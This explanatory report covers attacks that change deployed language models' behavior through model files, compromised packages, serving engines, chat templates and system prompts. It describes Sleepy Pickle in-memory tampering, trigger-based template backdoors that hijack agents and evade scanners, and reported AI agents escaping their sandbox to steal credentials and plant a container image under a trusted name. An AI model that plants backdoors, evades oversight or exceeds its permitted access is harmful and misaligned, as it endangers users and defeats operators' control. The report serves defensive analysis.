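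An attack on a host can still bring an intruder close to models that other people use. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that a malicious dataset had run code inside its processing systems. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* describes AI agents that stole cloud credentials there and moved between internal clusters. The company told reporters it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The host was seriously compromised, but the attack had no known effect on any model's behavior.

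### Changing the model in memory

Code that runs during loading can also modify the model being loaded. The security company Trail of Bits built a demonstration of this technique, called Sleepy Pickle, and introduced it in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024). The attacker adds code to a pickle file that contains a normal model. When the victim loads the file, the code alters the model in memory, and the program continues as usual.

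If $W$ stands for the weights stored in the file, an honest load gives the engine $\theta = W$. With Sleepy Pickle the engine may instead receive

$$\theta = g(W, e),$$

where $g$ is the attacker's code and $e$ is anything that code can observe about the machine, such as the date. In one demonstration, the code checked the computer's time zone before deciding whether to alter the model. An auditor in another country could load the same file and get $g(W,e) = W$, the normal model.

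Users may therefore see behavior that the weights on disk would not produce. Trail of Bits concludes that a static comparison cannot reveal the change, which is true of the stored weights because they are the original ones. A hash of the whole file would still differ from the developer's, because the file includes the added code (less than 0.1% of the file in the demonstration). But this check fails if the code arrives in a different pickle file. Trail of Bits notes that a pickle file that isn't a model can corrupt other models loaded alongside it, and the model's own file would then match the developer's byte for byte.

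Restarting the engine doesn't help either, because each reload runs the code again.

In the first of three demonstrations by Trail of Bits, the code edited a small share of the weights of GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, to make it repeat a dangerous medical falsehood while leaving its other knowledge intact. A falsehood was planted in PoisonGPT in a similar way, but its altered weights were already in the published file.

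The other two demonstrations did not change the weights, even in memory, but replaced parts of the program around them. In one, the model recorded the private data it processed and released it when a document contained a trigger. In the other, the model added malicious links to its summaries of web pages. Comparing the weights in memory with the originals would reveal no difference in either case, because the change is in $c$, the engine's code.

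By corrupting the model, an attacker can do harm through its ordinary answers, which the operator's defenses must let through. Code that tries to steal data is easier to block, since it runs on a machine the attacker has never seen, where a firewall or an isolated container may stop it. But corrupting a model requires a convincing working model and a reason to target its users, while theft requires only a file with a well-known name. That may be why model corruption has remained confined to research while credential theft has spread.

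### How common are unsafe files?

In the newest broad measurement, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of the 16,661 such repositories in March 2025, about 44.9% contained a pickle file. Earlier estimates ranged from 41% to 55%, so safetensors had not replaced pickle. The repositories containing pickle files, which included models from Meta, Google and Microsoft, had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month.

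These numbers measure exposure, and nearly all pickle files are harmless. About 1.7 billion of those monthly downloads came from repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, which many users presumably loaded instead. More than 400 million came from repositories with no alternative to pickle.

Kellas and colleagues found that leading developers release large language models in safetensors, which lowers the risk. But some people who adapted Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 published their versions with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. The survey is more than a year and a half old, so the use of the two formats may have changed since.

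### What file scanners catch

Hugging Face runs an antivirus program and several specialized scanners on uploaded files. The specialized scanners mostly look for functions that a model should not need, such as ones that run commands or open network connections. Some search the file without running it, while others load it in a controlled setting and monitor what it does.

A restricted loader permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch's weights-only loader works this way and has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyzes the source code of the library that made a model to work out which functions a genuine file would need, and blocks the rest. They compared four tools on 84 malicious files, some real and some made for testing, and 252 harmless ones.

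| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the file load | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| Weights-only loader | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

Trail of Bits argued in 2024 that dedicated attackers can get past both scanners and restricted loaders. The comparison supports this for scanners, but the restricted loaders stopped every malicious file. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack built only from permitted functions, though they do not rule one out.

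A restricted loader blocks some harmless models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained a model that the weights-only loader would not open. Some libraries turn off the protection so that their models will load, which leaves users relying on scanners again. One harmless language model with over a million downloads loads only if its library turns off the protection, and Hugging Face's scanner marks the model's file as suspicious. To confirm that the file was safe, the researchers had to read both its operations and the library's code, which few users would do.

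Scanners have missed real attacks as well as test files. They missed the two models that ReversingLabs reported and the mining code in the most downloaded of the fake Qwen2 repositories. They also gave no warning about the March pickle file, some because it was still queued for scanning.

How much should a clean scan reassure anyone? By Bayes' rule, it changes the odds that a file is bad as follows:

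$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{good})}.$$

Suppose "bad" means that the file contains malicious code. With ModelScan's results, the last fraction is $0.107/0.937$, or about 0.11, so a clean scan cuts the odds that the file is bad to about a ninth. This helps against careless attackers, but if an attacker runs a public scanner before uploading and discards any file that fails, the fraction is close to 1 and a clean scan barely changes the odds.

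The scanner looks for code and doesn't interpret the weights, so a model with a learned backdoor is just as likely to pass as one without. A clean scan is therefore no evidence about what the model has learned to do.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A program that loads only safetensors files cannot run Sleepy Pickle's code from the weights file. Independent security audits have supported the claim that the format is safe. Trail of Bits recommends using safetensors and only models from trusted organizations.

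The format leaves out the model's architecture (how its layers connect), so the loading program usually gets it from an established library and a configuration file. For unusual models, the repository can supply its own Python code, which runs if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. The miners spread this way, and their code ran before the program loaded any model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) treats this kind of loading as a security problem in its own right. The November 2026 attacker used both pickle files and repository code. PyTorch's default setting would have blocked the pickle files, according to ThreatRoundup, but it has no effect on Python code that the user has agreed to run.

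Leaving the setting off has not always stopped malicious code from running. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, that let a malicious configuration file run code even when the user had forbidden it. Organizations that followed the recommended security guidance could still be affected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). A month later, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

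Safetensors also doesn't protect against a malicious chat template, which is stored in a separate file, or against malicious behavior trained into the weights, as in JFrog's secret-stealing version of Qwen3-8B.

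## How do compromised software packages and serving programs reach the model?

An operator who loads only safetensors files still runs a lot of code written by outsiders. The inference engine, the gateway and the packages they depend on can read prompts and answers, and some can also access the weights. Attackers put malicious code into several such packages between 2022 and 2026. In the cases below, investigators found code that stole credentials or mined cryptocurrency, and reported no change to any model's answers.

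### LiteLLM, March 2026

The request-routing program LiteLLM gives an application access to more than 100 models. TeamPCP's attack on it began with the security scanner Trivy. On March 19, 2026, the group used stolen credentials to publish a poisoned Trivy release. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also altered 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's automation service, so a project set to use an older version could receive the poisoned one.

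LiteLLM believes the compromise started with Trivy, which it ran automatically to check its own code (*Security Update*, 2026). The public advisory, which Schaumann circulated in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), describes the next step as the exposure of an access token through Trivy. In *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026), Willison thinks the attackers probably obtained credentials for PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install packages. Those credentials would let them publish new versions of LiteLLM directly, without touching its source code or usual release process.

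The first malicious version appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and a second followed soon after. The malicious code in the first ran when a program loaded the gateway, while the second needed only to be installed. Both versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other computers, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. They sent what they found to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. According to the advisory, the code also installed a persistent program, disguised as a telemetry service, that contacted the attackers' server for further instructions.

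Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that the attack was discovered because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it was stealing from. PyPI quarantined both versions after they had been available for about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. Trend Micro suspects that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed, so the quick discovery is little evidence of good monitoring.

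Anyone who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version could have received the malicious code. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could have received it too, because other packages install it as a dependency. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run, was safe because it specified exact dependency versions.

The company then audited its releases from the preceding months, partly by comparing each published package with its source code. The same comparison would have exposed the March versions, because their malicious code was never in the source repository.

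The malicious code in the first version was in the file that runs the gateway's server, which handles every prompt. Neither LiteLLM nor the advisory describes that code as reading or rewriting prompts or answers. Tampering through the foothold is harder to rule out, since its "further instructions" could have included any program. Nobody has reported that the attackers used it to tamper with a model, but finding no tampering code in the two packages would not show what the attackers might have sent later to a machine that nobody cleaned.

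### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated build environments and began signing its Docker images, but an intruder still got through seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that went into a public repository on May 27. The file contained the master key to a tool the company used to run AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the exposed keys, but never revoked the master key.

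On October 10 the intruder used the key to enter the agent tool and found a GitHub token there belonging to the owner of the company's account. The token gave the intruder control of all the company's repositories. The intruder then stole the tokens of two engineers who had permission to maintain the code.

Publishing a release normally required two approvals, one from an authorized engineer and one from an account locked to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to get bug fixes out faster, letting any two engineers publish a release. The intruder pointed the release program at a malicious repository, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the intruder turn the rule off anyway. They believe the intruder used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries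 in the logs.

The company's own pipeline therefore built, signed and published the malicious version, as LiteLLM acknowledges. The Docker images, which had been safe in March, were malicious this time, and users who checked an image's signature would have found it valid.

The release went out at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI copy was frozen at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

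In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed the malware for Microsoft and report that it steals credentials and loads further code from outside. Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, lists cloud logins, developer secrets and AI keys among its targets. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, the intruder looked mainly for tokens for inference services. Such a token lets a thief send requests to a model at someone else's expense, but does not normally let the thief change the model. This choice of target fits an attacker who wants free computing or something to sell much better than one who wants to influence what models say.

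### Other poisoned packages

In December 2022, people who installed the daily test version of PyTorch on Linux received a malicious package along with it. An attacker had uploaded the package to PyPI under the name of one of PyTorch's dependencies, and the installer downloaded the public copy instead of PyTorch's. The malicious package collected files and login keys from users' machines. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

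In December 2024, attackers exploited the automated build process of Ultralytics, a company that makes popular image-recognition software, and published versions of the software that mined cryptocurrency. They published two more malicious versions a few days later, before the project had fully removed their access.

In May 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was the official library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it calls Mistral's service directly, without loading that library.

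Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its AI model Claude Mythos 5 mistakenly uploaded a malicious package to a public repository during a misconfigured security test.

### How a stolen package could change answers

A package compromise could change a model's behavior if the malicious code interferes with prompts and answers directly, or if the attacker uses stolen credentials to change the model's files. Both possibilities are inferences from the access that attackers had, not documented outcomes of the incidents above.

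Take direct interference at the gateway. Let $s$ be the system prompt and $u$ the user's message, as before. The gateway turns them into a request $r(s,u)$, the model produces an answer $y$, and the gateway passes on $w(y)$. The user receives

$$w(y), \qquad \text{where } y \sim P\big(\,\cdot \mid r(s,u)\big).$$

An uncompromised gateway keeps the meaning of the request and returns the answer unchanged. A compromised one could add an instruction to every request through $r$, or replace a link in every answer through $w$. Checking the weights would not detect either change. If the answer is an agent's tool call, rewriting it could change a command that the agent's machine then runs.

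Gateways routinely rewrite requests because providers expect different formats. In July 2026, a faulty update to LiteLLM moved the system messages in some requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent through Amazon's cloud. Claude's answers remained correct, but the provider could reuse less of the text it had already processed. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of reused text fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. The fault lasted six days, and LiteLLM says the only symptoms were the lower reuse rate and the higher bill. Customers would not get that warning from a malicious rewrite that left costs unchanged.

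Malicious code inside the inference engine could also change the scores from which the engine picks each token, or edit the weights in memory, much as Trail of Bits did with code from a pickle file. Installing a clean version of the engine and restarting it would normally end the interference.

Stolen credentials could do more lasting damage. Suppose a poisoned package steals a key to the cloud storage where an operator keeps a model's weights. If the key allows writing, the thief could replace the weights, and the engine would load the replacement at its next restart. The thief could also replace a saved system prompt or training data stored this way. These attacks depend on the operator not comparing the files with a trusted copy. Many stolen keys won't meet all of these conditions, and nobody has published figures on how many would.

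However, attackers have repeatedly used stolen credentials to change other people's software. They used them to poison the Trivy scanner, apparently used the scanner to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and then used those to publish two poisoned LiteLLM releases. Writing to a model repository with a stolen key would be technically similar. As with malicious model files, attackers may simply lack a motive.

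In March, LiteLLM told affected users to clean up by replacing all their secrets, looking for leftover files and checking which versions they had installed. Those steps are sensible after a theft, but an operator who hosts models should also check everything the stolen credentials could have written to. Removing the package and replacing the keys would leave an altered checkpoint in place.

### Were models altered in the Hugging Face intrusion?

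The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best test so far of whether access to a model hub leads to altered models. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, and they had broken out of their isolated environment. OpenAI states in its technical report that on July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform, which allows changing files on the hub.

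Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets and gained full control of at least one. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and submitted a draft change, which was closed and never became part of any release. OpenAI says agents published datasets and created repositories on the hub, but it doesn't describe any change to a hosted model. The agents were looking for solutions to their test problems, so they had little reason to alter a model.

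Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. This statement covers only public models, not private ones. The disclosure makes a stronger claim about the company's container images and published packages, saying they were "verified clean", which implies that someone examined them.

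Hugging Face looked for tampering by using AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. It does not describe comparing the hosted models with earlier copies. A complete log with no writes to a model would be good evidence that the models are intact, but the agents can't find actions missing from the log. An upload made with a user's stolen token might also look like an ordinary update by that user.

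Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical account published 11 days later, explains how the agents got in and moved between systems. Dubach, who analyzed the incident online, cautions that the agents may have had the access to change the software in a release even if no unauthorized change was found. Most likely, no public model changed, but this conclusion is based on an investigation of the agents' actions and on their apparent aims rather than on a published check of the models themselves.

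The same agents came closer to a package compromise inside OpenAI. OpenAI's research systems fetched software from an internal store instead of the public internet, and that store served an environment used for both training and evaluation. An agent placed its own container image in the store under a trusted name. Any test machine that requested the trusted image could have received and run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The agent was trying to win a hacking exercise, but the episode shows that an internal copy of public software needs the same checks as the public original.

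### Wrong answers from an unaltered engine

Serving programs can also corrupt answers when nobody has tampered with them. An inference engine processes many customers' requests together, and those requests share its key-value cache. If $x_A$ is one customer's request and $x_B$ is someone else's, then the answer $y$ to the first should not depend on the second:

$$P(y \mid x_A, x_B) = P(y \mid x_A).$$

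In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in serving programs by fuzzing them, which means running them on a huge number of automatically varied inputs to find ones that make them misbehave. Their tool, GRIEF, varies the timing of whole groups of requests. It makes requests overlap, cancels some halfway through and splices together sequences that have already strained the serving program. Ordinary tests send one request at a time and check the answer, so they miss faults that appear only when requests overlap.

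The researchers tested two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, for eight hours each. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers confirmed ten. Two have received entries in the public catalog of known security flaws. Their breakdown by type accounts for 13 of the 15:

| Type of fault | Found | Confirmed | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 7 | 7 | Content from one request affects another's answer |
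| Poor performance | 4 | 2 | One customer's requests stall other customers' |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 | The serving process stops |

The faults in the first row can change behavior while the weights stay intact. In one example, the engine reused old cached results from another request, and the model confidently gave a wrong value from that request. The same bug could also make a model's reasoning much longer or trap it in an endless loop. In a third case, the model gave an answer first and then tried to justify it. The server reported no error in any of these cases, and a user would probably have blamed the model.

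Since engines can give slightly different answers for harmless reasons, GRIEF replays each suspicious request under controlled conditions. It finds the first position $p$ where the original answer $y$ and the replayed answer $y'$ differ, then computes

$$\Delta = L_p(y'_p) - L_p(y_p),$$

where $L_p$ gives the logarithm of each token's probability in the replay. Suppose the replay gives its own token a probability of 45% and the original token 43%. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.05, and the two were nearly tied, so rounding could explain the difference. If the probabilities are 90% and 0.1%, $\Delta$ is about 6.8, and the original token was very unlikely unless something had gone wrong. GRIEF dismisses a case only if $\Delta$ is small and the original token is among the replay's top candidates.

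For some faults, GRIEF can also monitor how the engine stores and reuses cache blocks. This can reveal that two requests wrongly shared a block, even before an answer goes wrong. GRIEF reports such a finding only if it recurs in at least two thirds of repeated runs.

The performance faults affect availability more than integrity, though they can be severe. In vLLM, one customer's requests made other customers wait 1,361 times as long for the first word of an answer, then stopped their answers entirely. The server stayed up and reported no error.

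Zhao and colleagues used a model with only half a billion parameters so that the tests would run quickly. The faults are in how the engines manage requests, so a larger model would not by itself prevent them. The study doesn't measure how often the faults occur in commercial services, but accidental faults can reach customers, as Anthropic found in 2025 when serving bugs made some of Claude's answers worse.

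An attacker could also trigger such faults on purpose. The study assumes the attacker is an ordinary customer who sends valid requests and has no special access to the server, so they would not need to poison a package or steal a credential. Comparing the engine's files with the official release would not reveal the fault, because the official release contains it too.

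## How can altered chat templates and system prompts change behavior while the weights stay the same?

The system prompt and chat template supply text that comes before the user's message. The real attacks described so far had no reported effect on a working model's answers, but changes to this text have altered answers in public. New instructions made xAI's chatbot Grok misbehave several times in 2025. In November 2026, a researcher found models on Hugging Face with templates altered to serve an attacker.

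### Why text in the operator's place carries authority

The chat template's markers show the model where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions in the system prompt more weight than anything the user writes. An airline, for example, needs its support chatbot to follow its refund rules even when a customer insists on different ones.

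The markers show where text sits in the prompt but not who wrote it, so an intruder who writes in the operator's place gets the operator's authority. *BadTemplate*, which tested six open and three closed models, reports that planted instructions worked better in the system position than in the user's. Fogel and colleagues explain the difference by comparing templates with hostile web pages. Text on a web page reaches the model as material to read, so the attack succeeds only if the model treats it as an instruction. A template can put the same text where instructions normally go.

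They also found that models that follow instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit, but they did not establish that one causes the other. Fogel concludes in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (2026) that the decisive factor is who controls the template, not whether the model is aligned.

A template backdoor is simple to describe. Let $T$ be the official template, $s$ the operator's system prompt, $u$ the conversation and $a$ the text the attacker wants to add. The altered template $T'$ produces

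$$T'(s,u) = \begin{cases} T(a+s,\,u) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger,}\\ T(s,u) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a+s$ means the attacker's text followed by the operator's. Without the trigger, the model reads exactly the tokens it would have read with the official template, so its probabilities are exactly the same. Edited neurons always leave some small difference in a model's calculations, but a dormant template leaves none.

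### Altered templates in the laboratory

Fogel and colleagues altered the chat templates of 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the official and the altered template, and with and without the trigger, to separate the backdoor's effect from any effect of the trigger phrase alone. The triggers were everyday phrases that users might type anyway, so the attacker does not have to be present to activate the backdoor.

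In the first test, the added text asked for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The models answered 500 questions in each condition.

| Model family | Accuracy with official template, no trigger | Accuracy with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen | 91% | 25% |
| Mistral | 86% | 16% |
| Aya Expanse | 95% | 7% |
| Gemma | 93% | 7% |
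| Phi | 89% | 20% |
| Average over all 18 models | 90% | 15% |

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, the triggered model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer is a priest. Someone who didn't already know that would have had no reason to doubt the model's answer.

With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the baseline on average. Even that small gap is weak evidence about the backdoor's effect. Without the trigger, the altered template produced the same prompts as the official one, so any difference in accuracy must have been due to chance.

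A second test measured whether the models could be made to insert the attacker's link into their answers. They did so in about 90% of triggered cases when the link was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the answer's formatting and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the link in the other conditions.

Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), using three of the 18 models. Success rates differed from the original rates by less than 5% on average. The engine fills in the template before the model computes anything, so each model received the same altered prompt on all four engines.

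The consequences are more serious when the model can act. In all four triggered trials of one demonstration, a shopping agent built on Qwen3-14B sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server as soon as the checkout form appeared, then completed the purchase normally. In another demonstration, a coding agent added the attacker's script to a web application while making legitimate improvements, and didn't mention the script in its summary. Without the trigger, the shopping agent behaved normally in all three trials and the coding agent in all five.

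The larger test covered 3,868 agent episodes on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. About a quarter combined the altered template with the trigger, and the rest were comparisons. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered episodes with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. On Agent Security Bench, it succeeded in 83% with Mistral-8B and 34% with GPT-OSS-20B, though GPT-OSS-20B also picked the attacker's tool 17% of the time with an official template and no trigger.

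The results are too uneven to support Fogel and colleagues' conclusion that template backdoors reliably hijack agents. They attribute Qwen's low hijacking figure to its long reasoning, which often stayed on the user's task or ran out of space before the model acted. They don't count this as a safety property, because the model wasn't refusing the planted instructions, and a differently configured Qwen might well carry out more of them.

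The benchmarks offer four defenses against hostile text, which mostly mark off untrusted material or remind the model of its real task. Three made little or no difference. The fourth cut the attack's success rate with Mistral from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. All four are designed for hostile text in the material an agent reads, while a template adds its text to the instructions themselves.

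### Can anyone spot an altered template?

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, where none of the automated scans raised an alert. The templates contained none of the malware or unsafe code that the scans check for. The researchers later removed the models. They also informed Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

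A template is far easier to inspect than a set of weights because it is readable text. An operator can extract it from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the developer's official version. Reviewing a whole hub takes less work than the number of files suggests, since the 1.8 million GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues counted contain only 3,130 distinct templates.

Many legitimate templates also differ from the official ones because operators add their own instructions, adjust the formatting for a particular program or build in safety rules. *AgentProv* (2026) checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, and found that 44% deviated from the model's official template, some by adding hidden system prompts. A provider may have an innocent reason for such a prompt, but the customer does not know it is there, and a simple comparison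 cannot distinguish it from an attack.

Fogel and colleagues therefore suggest scanning for templates that check the user's words for a particular phrase and then add instructions. Such a scanner would have caught both altered files they used as test cases, but they acknowledge that a careful attacker could disguise this pattern. If the developer signed the template, checking the signature would detect any change, though it would also reject legitimate customization unless the operator signed its own version.

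### Altered templates on the public hub

When Fogel and colleagues first reported their results in February 2026, they did not know whether anyone was using such templates in real attacks. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson had looked for them among the roughly 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January. Removing duplicates left about 50 templates worth reading. Some differed from the version shown on the model's page, but for ordinary reasons, such as supporting a different program. Hodgkinson described the danger as plausible but unexploited.

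In another audit that year, *Canary*, a small anonymous project, scanned 185,000 models and reported 24 dangerous templates. Twenty tried to exploit old flaws in model-loading programs to run code on the user's machine. The other four ran no code but changed what the model said. The one the project describes in detail comes from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been somebody's experiment.

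The first clear attacks date from November 2026. On November 26, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the Malspark project and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

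An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models on November 22 and 24. Both were advertised as "uncensored" versions without the usual refusals, and both had a Windows program hidden after the weights. Their templates were clean until November 26, when the account replaced them with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. Loading a model did not start the hidden program, but a user who copied and ran the command would unpack it. The program stole passwords, targeted cryptocurrency wallets and could watch the screen and webcam.

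Anyone who checked the template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong, but a later download of what looked like the same model would have contained the altered version. The account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models expected to be released soon, so it was probably preparing to repeat the scheme.

The other three models, from an account called timdedid, were identical files and targeted coding agents. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

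These campaigns changed the model's behavior mainly to reach the user's computer. The Mir2k templates had no trigger and made every answer look odd, so they were poorly concealed. The timdedid template better fits the definition of a backdoor, since its users would have seen normal answers to many messages. Neither attacker appears to have wanted the model to express different opinions or give subtly bad advice.

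The attacks were also rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories Düzgün scanned contained GGUF files. Five of these were malicious, about one in 45,000, but the scan captured a single day and could find only the patterns it was designed to recognize. The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's headline is the number of downloads, some of which came before the Mir2k templates changed. Nobody has published a count of infected machines.

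Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. One copy was still available that day on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified the copy without downloading it by matching its published hash to that of the malicious file. Hashes can help people find known bad files, but Cornelißen warns that an unchanged hash shows only that a file is the same, not that it is harmless.

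Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and most models of useful size are larger.

### System prompts that an outsider could rewrite

An attacker who alters a chat template has to persuade people to download the altered file. The system prompt is already on the operator's machines, often in a database or settings file, so an intruder with write access can change the instructions for every user at once.

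In February 2026, an AI agent built by the security company CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal AI system of the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent gained full read and write access to the production database in under two hours, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. That database contained 95 system prompts, which set how Lilli answered, cited sources and refused requests. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* points out that an attacker could have rewritten them without changing any code or releasing a new version. The rewritten prompts would have altered the advice Lilli gave to more than 40,000 consultants.

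CodeWall did not report changing any prompt, so the case shows only an opportunity to change the model's behavior. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact requests it used, which makes its account hard to check. McKinsey says it fixed the flaws within hours and that outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. An investigation into stolen data does not necessarily settle whether anyone changed the prompts.

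### Grok's instructions in 2025

The best-documented changes to a live system prompt happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, so thousands of people could see the effects. The company blamed some changes on employees acting without permission, but it made others itself.

| Date | What changed | How the change came about |
|---|---|---|
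| February | Grok had to disregard sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee acted without approval, according to xAI |
| May 14 | Grok had to give a particular response on a political topic | An "unauthorized modification", according to xAI |
| July 4 weekend | Grok should treat media viewpoints as biased and not avoid politically incorrect claims | xAI published the change itself |
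| July 7 | Old instructions about replying to posts came back | An update to xAI's own code, which the company called a mistake |

Users discovered the February change because Grok would show them its system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, replied that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Babuschkin as saying that xAI removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. This explanation comes from the company, and no outside investigator has confirmed it.

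The May change was much more obvious. Grok began raising the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked about a pitcher's pay and got an answer that did not mention baseball. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had broken company rules by changing the prompt in the early hours of May 14.

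Soon afterward, Grok's answers also cast doubt on how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the instruction may have included a general direction to distrust mainstream accounts, which Grok then applied to a subject the instruction's author had not intended. The evidence for that wording is Grok's own description of its prompt, and chatbots can easily make up such descriptions.

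In the worst incident, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Many news reports linked this to an instruction xAI had added over the holiday weekend, but the company blamed a code update from the previous night. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update restored instructions that xAI had retired, and it was live for 16 hours.

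To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and tested how Grok's answers changed. In the resulting statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), xAI blamed three lines that told Grok to be blunt, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging, human way. xAI said these lines led Grok to repeat hateful views that were already in the conversation. Removing instructions is a sensible way to look for a cause, but xAI did not publish the tests, so outsiders can't tell how much the weekend's change contributed.

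The New York Times later tested the effect of Grok's prompts more openly. Its reporters accessed Grok through xAI's developer interface, supplied the system prompts that the company had used on different dates, and asked the same 41 political questions with each prompt. By July 11, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, according to the Times report quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. A business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions was much more neutral, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

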